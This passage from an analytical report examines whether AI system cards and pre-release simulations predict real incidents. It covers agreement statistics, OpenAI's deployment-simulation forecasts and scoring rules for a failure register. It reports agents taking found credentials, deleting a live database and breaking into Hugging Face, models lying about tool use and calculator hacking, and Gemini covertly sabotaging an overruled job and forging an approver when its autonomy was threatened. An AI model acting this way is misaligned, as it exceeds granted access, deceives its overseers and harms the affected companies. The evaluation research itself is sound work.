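Matching is harder when the alternatives are cards for other models. If several cards from early 2026 described agents taking credentials they had found, judges might do no better than chance on PocketOS, even though the warning in the Opus 4.6 card was accurate. A score near chance would mean that the warning applied to coding agents in general. The warning would still be useful to customers, but it would be a poor reason to praise one card for its foresight.

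The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, in which security practitioners rank the main risks of software built on language models, could serve as the generic list. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the experts' ranking with one they derived from 6,639 incidents and found only weak agreement. The list may still be a strong decoy, because it can include the right danger even if it ranks that danger badly. The 2025 edition already included "excessive agency", roughly the risk of giving an AI system more freedom or access than it needs, which fits PocketOS quite well. The passage about borrowed tokens would have to be more specific to beat this decoy.

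The 2026 edition of the list would also be an unfair decoy for an incident from April, because it came out in August and gives incident data a quarter of the weight in its ranking.

### Agreement between judges

If two judges keep choosing different reports, the match probably depends on who is judging. Agreement can be misleading, however, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa allows for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

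κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judges agree and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two judges look at 100 pairs, each made up of a report and an incident, and say whether they match. Each judge finds ten matches, but they have only five in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 pairs that both reject, so *P*<sub>o</sub> is 90%. Two judges who each said "match" at random 10% of the time would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 90% suggests.

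Kappa also depends on the definition of chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes several definitions, including one in which each judge tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, *P*<sub>e</sub> is 50%, and the same 100 answers give a kappa of 0.80. To interpret a reported kappa, readers therefore need to know which definition the study used.

When matches are very rare, kappa can be low even though the judges almost always agree. If two judges each accept a different pair out of 100, they agree on the other 98, and kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports a similar effect. One AI judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The four-report test largely avoids this problem because each position in the list is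 the right answer about equally often and chance agreement is about 25%.

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers relabelled the causes of 31 service failures and got a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) handles weak agreement sensibly. Its researchers checked 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children and reported how well the coders agreed before they discussed their differences. Agreement on how the systems had failed was below the usual threshold of 0.80, so the researchers treat findings based on those codes as provisional.

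Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. They may all choose the same decoy because it has a memorable phrase, so a study needs to report both kappa and the number of correct picks.

### Two studies that coded incidents afterwards

Two papers from August 2026 classified incidents whose outcomes were already known. The first, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and breaches of safety or legal rules. An engineer at Meta then classified 20 of the real incidents using only the class definitions and the incident descriptions. The engineer's classifications matched the paper's on all 20 (kappa = 1.00), compared with the 21% agreement expected by chance.

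The engineer had not seen Bajaj's answers or any worked examples, so copying can't explain the result. The agreement is good evidence that someone other than Bajaj can apply the definitions. The engineer flagged four cases as borderline and still reached the same answers as Bajaj. But 20 incidents are too few to show that agreement is always perfect, since two people who agree 86% of the time would agree on all 20 in about 5% of such samples.

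The result also doesn't show that the classes reflect the real causes. Bajaj does not report disguising the incidents, and the dataset includes famous ones, such as the New York lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bajaj also discloses citing the engineer's earlier paper on failures of AI agents, so the two may have shared assumptions about what counts as a cause. Neither of them had to choose between an earlier report and a decoy, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone foresaw the incidents.

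The second paper makes a claim closer to foresight. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should rely less on training a model to behave and more on the software around it, such as permission checks and sandboxes. They collected 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and asked whether layers of such software could have stopped each one. They coded 40 as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's goals.

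The survey includes its sources and the decision on each case, so critics can recode the incidents and challenge particular answers. It claims to show a recurring pattern, not to prove what caused each incident. However, it reports no second coder for the incidents, so it is unclear how many of the 40 another reader would accept. The coding is also very prone to hindsight bias, because a coder who knows that an agent deleted a database can easily think of the permission check that would have stopped it. The figure of 40 does not show how many of those checks a careful engineer would have put in place beforehand.

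A blinded version could give engineers descriptions of AI systems as they were before anything went wrong, mixed with descriptions of similar systems that had no known incident. The engineers would choose, say, three safeguards for each system, and other people would check whether those safeguards would have stopped the real incident. If the engineers' choices would have stopped only 15 of the 40 incidents coded as fully preventable, the other 25 would still be preventable in the sense that some safeguard existed, but it would be less reasonable to blame a company for not choosing it.

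### Judges who recognise the incident

Blinding fails if the judges recognise the incident. Someone who followed the news in April 2026 would probably recognise a description of a coding agent wiping a car rental company's database in nine seconds, and might remember that the agent was running Claude. An AI judge's training data may contain thousands of pages about the case, including articles that quote the system card.

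Recognising even a few incidents can spoil the result. If a judge recognises four of the 12 incidents, picks the right report for those, and guesses the other eight, the chance of seven or more correct picks rises from 1.4% to 32%.

Using obscure incidents helps, but public details are often sparse, and many of these incidents are known only because the developer described them in its own documents. They may also differ from the famous ones, so even if judges could match minor coding accidents to the right cards, that would not show that anyone had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

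An editor could also disguise famous incidents, for example by turning the car rental company into a dental practice and leaving out the nine seconds. The borrowed token would have to stay because the Opus 4.6 card might have predicted it, but that detail could also make the case recognizable. Disguising an incident more heavily leaves less to match. The editor should also work from early accounts, since later writers may have borrowed phrases from the report they believed had predicted the event.

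The researchers can ask judges afterwards whether they recognised each incident, and count the unrecognised ones separately. But people may not realise they are remembering something, and an AI model's answer to this question is not very reliable. A stricter check is to show a separate group of judges the disguised incident without any reports and ask them to name the company or the model. If many can, the disguise has failed.

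The most promising remedy for AI judges is to use a model whose training data ends before the incident. Such a model can't have been exposed to the news coverage, provided it has no web access and its developer did not add newer material in a later update. Stated cut-off dates are sometimes approximate, so the researchers should first test whether the model can answer questions about other events from the same weeks.

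Older models may also be worse judges. Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort their incidents into categories, and when people checked the labels, accuracy ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. If an older model scored near chance, the cards might be uninformative, or the model might have read them badly. To tell which, the researchers could first test the model on invented incidents that each clearly match one report.

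## Predictions fixed before the results were seen

A study needs blinded judges only when someone has to decide afterwards whether a passage in the report matches the incident. Nobody has to make that judgment if a developer predicts before release how often a model will misbehave, then counts the misbehaviour after release by the same rule. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with the models behind ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

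### How the simulation works

The method, called deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, it had five steps.

1. The researchers took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
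4. The researchers fixed the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies, and the share it marked as bad became the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader marked GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

Most evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves under test conditions (*r*), but not how often those conditions arise in real use (*f*). In a random sample of ordinary conversations, these conditions occur about as often as they do in real use, so the share of bad replies is an estimate of *f* × *r*.

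The replayed conversations also look less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as lying about tools. It used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file.

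Because the same grader marks both sets of replies, nobody can broaden a category after the release to make a forecast fit. But the comparison doesn't test the grader. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### What was blind

The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they saw the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026 on the Open Science Framework, a public site for recording research plans. The measurement period ran from 12 to 26 March. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It says none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The update changed the predicted rates but not the categories, measurement period, hypotheses or scoring.

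The team made the forecasts in the main analysis without seeing the outcomes, but more than six weeks after release. The registration dates are on record, but there is only the team's word for when anyone first looked at the outcomes. By then, people at OpenAI could also have formed an impression of how GPT-5.4 behaved without opening the data.

The study describes its registration on 6 March as pre-release. But the measurement period was supposed to start seven days after release, and measurements began on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain this, and it matters little because the registration still came before the measurements.

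The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. These forecasts are still a useful check on the method, but researchers who can see the right answers may unintentionally adjust the method towards them.

### The three registered hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves more accurately than assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2. The second was that it would also be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had previously drawn bad replies. The researchers converted those test scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. This comparison covered only nine categories of harmful content. The third hypothesis was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of replies.

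For the first two, the researchers scored a forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If the forecast rate is *p* and the behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

They averaged the difference in penalty between the two methods over the nine categories. To see whether luck could explain the average, they recalculated it with the sign of the difference reversed in every possible combination of categories, 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 in all. In the final comparison with the difficult prompts, 24 of the 512 averages favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real one, so *p* = 24/512, or 0.047.

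The table gives the results at each stage, using the win counts and *p*-values that Williams and colleagues report.

| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

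The simulation never clearly beat the assumption of no change. In the April version it did better on average, but only because of a copying error. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7, which made "no change" look like a poor forecast for that category. With the right figure, the simulation did slightly worse.

The method did narrowly beat the baseline of difficult prompts. The researchers had also made a mistake in that baseline, and fixing it made the baseline stronger. Because they found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they write that the final result should not be called confirmatory. Both corrections counted against their own method, which is a reason to trust their account. But the only forecasts from early March did not convincingly beat either baseline.

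A model can answer every difficult prompt in a category safely and still fail in ordinary use, as GPT-5.4 did with non-violent crime. It gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts, so the baseline that used them predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

The third hypothesis held, since the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. Without that assumption, finding nothing could just mean that the audit missed something. Predicting no new type was also the safe guess, because only GPT-5.1 had introduced one among the releases studied. A behaviour just below the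 threshold would still occur about 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

### How close the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a simple forecast can produce a high correlation. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

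The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

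The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly, while assuming no change would have missed it. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have acted on it.

The most widely quoted result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. This result covers only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was not one of the registered hypotheses. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective analyses, although a forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the result as a finding about GPT-5.4. In the four cases from GPT-5.4,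 the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts were right twice.

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no direction, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without the ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine, not much better than chance.

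A forecaster also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot. The news site The Decoder reported in its summary that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", without mentioning that this applies only to large changes. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the difficult prompts.

The same selection affects the comparison with "no change". The simulation's forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but these are by definition the categories where "no change" does badly. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine.

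### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

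To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were now the right ones, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, and most of the largest errors did. The researchers suspect that the main fault, which they have since fixed, was running the model through different software from the real product. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect environment. The diagnosis is plausible, but they made it after seeing the errors, so it still has to be tested on later forecasts.

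Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that the audit can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI uses the same phrase in one place but elsewhere writes that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which makes it sound as if the audit had found the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released.

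The claim about calculator hacking was made in hindsight, like OpenAI's earlier statement that its current safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. The team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran the audit. The behaviour was also unusually easy to find because it was the most common kind of misalignment in the GPT-5.1 data. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence based on one relatively prevalent behaviour.

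In a better test, one group would train several unusual habits into a model, and another group would run the audit without knowing what the habits were. The second group would also report every other behaviour that the audit flagged as new. If the audit flagged 200 behaviours and three of them were real, a developer in a hurry might well have overlooked calculator hacking.

The next release could have provided a cleaner test of the whole method. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 estimated how often the model would produce harmful content, based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that by July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what GPT-5.5 did. It might have avoided this by keeping the old grading set-up and running it on GPT-5.5's real replies.

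The same card contains new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including 8.6 replies per 100,000 that break the harassment policy and a 40% rise in banned sexual content. It also reports no calculator hacking in the simulation. The simulation has improved, but given the earlier error this result is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such forecasts checkable in future cards.

### Agents that act on real systems

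Most of the incidents discussed so far involved agents, which are much harder to simulate than chat because an agent's next step can depend on files, websites and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues got around this by having a second model simulate the responses to the agent's commands. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some online services. They then showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of a session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

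This part used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulated rates for GPT-5.4 were close to its real ones. This is evidence that the simulation was realistic, but replaying a model's own sessions is easier than predicting a new model's behaviour.

The GPT-5.6 card, dated 9 July 2026, reports a later simulation of staff coding work in which Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These were actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as getting around security controls. OpenAI had seen a similar increase when monitoring real internal use. In one real case, Sol searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running, without the user's permission.

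Two days later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face. The warning was published before the attack and concerned what the model *would* do, so it came closer to predicting the attack than the capability findings that people quoted afterwards. But it described ordinary coding by employees, whereas the attack began in a hacking test with safeguards switched off and was mostly carried out by an internal research model. The card also described the absolute rates as low. A careful reader could have expected Sol to overstep its permissions more often than GPT-5.5, but had little reason to expect a break-in at another company.

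For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the exercise on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But flags for searching for credentials, a behaviour like the one at PocketOS, became more common. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, the simulated sessions evidently looked more like an evaluation than real work did, which weakens one of the main arguments for the method.

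### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. To see what outsiders could do without the private data, OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older ChatGPT models.

The forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but better than one might expect from such old data. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the same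 rate as in real use, even though the original conversations took place before that model existed.

In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. The averages hide this weakness, which matters more for incidents. Few of their conversations resemble an agent working through a long task. About two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

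Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but this mattered less. Without that reasoning, the average error in the study's misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference under the study's scoring. Accuracy fell most in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, on the 11 models both covered. They can't say whether the rankings match because both methods detect serious misalignment or because both mainly pick up ordinary faults such as invented facts. No one has checked the forecasts for other companies' models against real use, since only those companies have the data. An outsider can now make a forecast for ChatGPT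 but still needs OpenAI to check it.

### Why a rate is not an incident

A behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 replies should appear about 1,400 times in 700,000, which is plenty for checking a forecast. Serious incidents are much rarer. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything less common than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. If it did appear once, the estimate would be ten times too high. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this when estimating the rate, but they have not yet tried it.

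A bad reply also has to cause harm before it becomes an incident. If *h* is the share of bad actions that do, then

expected incidents = *N* × (*f* × *r*) × *h*,

where *N* is the number of tasks. Simulation estimates the part in brackets, and the developer may know *N*, but *h* depends largely on other people's systems. At Astra's rate of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, a million similar tasks would produce about 630. If one in 1,000 of those caused harm, there would probably be one incident or none. If one in ten did, there would be about 63. At PocketOS, the harm depended on a token with more power than its owner knew and on backups stored in the same place as the data, and no sample of the model's replies would have revealed either.

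Incidents can also build up over many steps. The ChatGPT study grades one reply at a time, but agents at OpenAI left one another messages and moved from one security flaw to the next for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Replaying a single turn would miss most of this activity.

Finally, old conversations show only how people used the previous model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what models can do. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, became popular only a few weeks before the attack. A sample of conversations from a month earlier would have contained few or no agents running on it, so even a perfect replay would probably have revealed little about how such agents would treat a maintainer who rejected their code.

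## How a register of predicted failures would be scored

OpenAI could check its forecasts against hundreds of thousands of real replies. Serious incidents are too rare to check forecasts this way, and the evidence about them often comes from customers or journalists. A developer could instead file a dated prediction of a specific failure in a public register, and outsiders would later decide whether it had come true.

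### Existing proposals and forecasts

No register of this kind seems to exist for AI incidents. The closest proposal is *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026). An outside agency would build forecasting systems from leading AI models and give them read-only access to each lab's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next 1 to 12 months. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development. Abaluck wants to compare these systems with human forecasters before anyone relies on them.

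In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests an easier exercise, in which a regulator writes new tests for a model, describes them to the developer, and asks it to predict the results without running them. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator would have less reason to trust its safety claims. This would show how well a developer can predict the results of one test from those of another, which is quite different from predicting incidents.

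Public forecasting sites already host questions about AI incidents. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many the OECD's monitor would count in healthcare between February and May 2026. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and at one point the median forecast among 135 forecasters was 75%. Both questions have a set period and a fairly clear outcome. But neither concerns a particular model or safety test, so the answers can't show whether an evaluation predicted later incidents.

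### Turning a warning into an entry

Lynch and colleagues call the failures in their summer 2026 simulations, including covert sabotage, "early warning signs". As it stands, the warning includes no date by which such failures should occur, so it can't be proved wrong.

The table turns it into an illustrative register entry with nine parts. Lynch and colleagues made no such prediction, and the figures for use and probability are invented.

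| Part | Entry | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in any product where it can edit files and run commands | It was the only model that sabotaged covertly more than once |
| Failure type | The agent changes an authorised job so that it no longer does what the operator ordered, and omits this from its first report | Excludes refusals and changes that the agent discloses |
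| Conditions | Real work, after someone in charge has overruled the agent's objection | Follows the simulation and excludes further tests |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Gives the prediction a date by which it can fail |
| Amount of use | About 10 million agent sessions; void below 5 million | A model that nobody uses causes no incidents |
| Probability | 5% | Calculated below |
| Resolution criterion | At least one event fits the parts above, and logs show that the agent had the order and made the change. Harm is not required | Separates sabotage from an ordinary fault |
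| Sources to search | AI Incident Database, OECD monitor, Google's own reports and court filings, up to 30 June 2028 | Leaves six months for late disclosures |
| Judges | Three people with no ties to Google or to whoever wrote the entry, who do not see the probability | They have no stake in the answer |

Broad and narrow entries both have drawbacks. An entry on all Gemini models would include Gemini 3.5 Flash, which intervened without permission in eight of its 20 runs but told the team every time. A narrow entry could miss failures in the newer models Google has since released, which customers may move to.

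Some close cases also depend on how the failure type is worded. Kimi K2.6's one covert act was making an unauthorised backup of the model without telling anyone. Lynch and colleagues counted this, but it would not count under the entry, because the job still did what the operator had ordered. Gemini's sabotage would count even though Gemini later admitted it, because the entry refers to the agent's first report.

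In another of their simulations, Gemini worked as a cybersecurity agent and learned that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It made unauthorised security changes and falsely named a manager as the approver. Nobody had overruled it, so a real case like this would fall outside the entry. A broader condition would include it but should be given a higher probability.

The entry does not require harm because the sabotage in the main simulation caused none. The project lead's questions exposed it before the altered model went into use. Wei and Heim would call this a near miss and count it as an incident, but they note that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Whoever writes an entry therefore has to specify whether it requires harm.

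Suppose that in one session in a million, someone overrules an agent's objection and the agent has the means to sabotage the job. Ten million sessions would then include ten such situations. Gemini's rate of covert sabotage was 55% in a scenario chosen to produce failures, so 10% seems a more reasonable guess for real work. That gives one expected case of sabotage. If such a case has a 5% chance of becoming public with adequate logs, the probability of a recorded incident is about 5%. If these situations are ten times as common, the probability is 39%.

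The entry assigns a low chance of publication because a company that discovers quiet sabotage in its own research may never tell anyone. It predicts a *recorded* incident, so a "no" in 2028 would be weak evidence that no sabotage had happened.

Abaluck's template has fewer parts but adds the model's causal role, which matters when several things contribute to a disaster. In the example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without certain biological safeguards, and the forecast is for an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people within about a year. The incident counts only if it would not have happened without GPT-7 or if access to the model contributed "substantially", which would probably be the hardest word for judges to apply.

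### The Brier score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The best-known rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty for one forecast is (*p* − *x*)². The score for *n* forecasts is the average penalty,

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *x*)².

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose a developer registers predictions for four events, and the first and last happen. The table compares its forecasts with those of someone who gives every event a probability of 0.25.

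| Forecast | Did it happen? | Penalty | Penalty for forecasting 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.5625 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.09 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0.9025 | 0.5625 |
| **Average** | | **0.291** | **0.313** |

The developer's score is only 7% better. The developer ranked three of the four events sensibly, but the event it thought least likely accounts for 78% of its total penalty. If that event had not happened, the developer would have scored 0.066 against 0.188, a 65% improvement.

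This may seem harsh, because the developer could have been right that an event had a 5% chance and been unlucky when it happened. Four predictions are too few to tell whether the developer was unlucky or wrong. Over 100 predictions at 5%, a well-informed developer should see about five events, and bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for 20.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score to stop forecasters from "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. (Brier's original formula adds up the penalties for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those used here.)

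The score discourages this because an honest probability has the lowest expected penalty. If a developer believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, it expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The developer can affect only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. A developer that believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 if it states 10%, 0.10 if it states 0%, and 0.25 if it states 50%.

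Counting hits encourages developers to issue more warnings, because extra warnings can add hits and carry no penalty. The Brier score discourages overstated warnings. If a warning has a 10% chance of coming true and a developer presents it as certain, the expected penalty is 0.9, ten times the expected penalty for stating 10%.

The square in the formula is essential. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a score based on the plain distance between *p* and *x* rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Someone who believes in a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so but only 0.10 for stating 0%. A register that used this score would encourage developers to state 0% for every failure they thought less than 50% likely.

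The Brier score works less well for very rare events. If a disaster happens, a developer that gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.98, and one that gave it a 0.01% chance gets 0.9998, though the second developer considered it 100 times less likely. A logarithmic score, which Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts, separates the two much more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who states 0% for something that then happens. A register could publish both scores, provided the people running it chose in advance which one would count.

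### A baseline without access to the tests

A score of 0.291 is hard to interpret on its own. It is usually converted to a skill score, 1 − *B*/*B*<sub>ref</sub>, where *B*<sub>ref</sub> is the score of a reference forecast. The 7% above is a skill score.

The register has to fix the reference forecast before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, someone could choose a reference afterwards using information that nobody had in advance. In the example, half of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and the developer's forecasts would look 16% worse than that reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson also object that a skill score based on the frequency in the same sample no longer strictly rewards honest forecasts.

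The best baseline for testing a claim of foresight is a forecast by people who have not seen the evaluation. They would read the same register entry and know the public facts, including past incidents. Any advantage the developer had over them would show how much its private information helped.

The probabilities invented earlier for PocketOS show why a reader's score should be compared with an outsider's. For the deletion of live data, a reader of Anthropic's card (95%) gets a penalty of 0.0025 and an outsider (90%) gets 0.01. For the agent's search for someone else's credentials, the reader (30%) gets 0.49 and the outsider (10%) gets 0.81. The reader's score is much worse on the second event, but the card improved the forecast by 0.32 there, compared with 0.0075 on the first.

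Chan suggests a similar control group, whose members would know only basic facts about a model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. To forecast incidents, they should also get the developer's usage estimates, because the developer could otherwise beat them just by knowing how many customers it expects. Withholding only the test results would isolate the value of the tests. After making their forecasts, the members could read the results and forecast again. If their second forecasts scored no better than the first, the evaluation added nothing they could use.

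A detailed prediction about forged approvals suggests that the developer has seen a model forge one, which can reveal part of the answer. The administrator could hide this clue by mixing in entries from other developers, with the names removed.

### What happened to registered clinical trials

Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. A clinical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain or days in hospital, and researchers who choose the main one afterwards can pick whichever makes the drug look best. Choosing this way resembles searching a system card for the passage that fits an incident. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 a committee of leading medical journals began requiring registration before a trial starts as a condition of publication.

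Researchers often changed their outcomes anyway. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in 2015. The published papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes that researchers had specified in advance, and they added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies, not counting changes that the papers declared.

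All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid this. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

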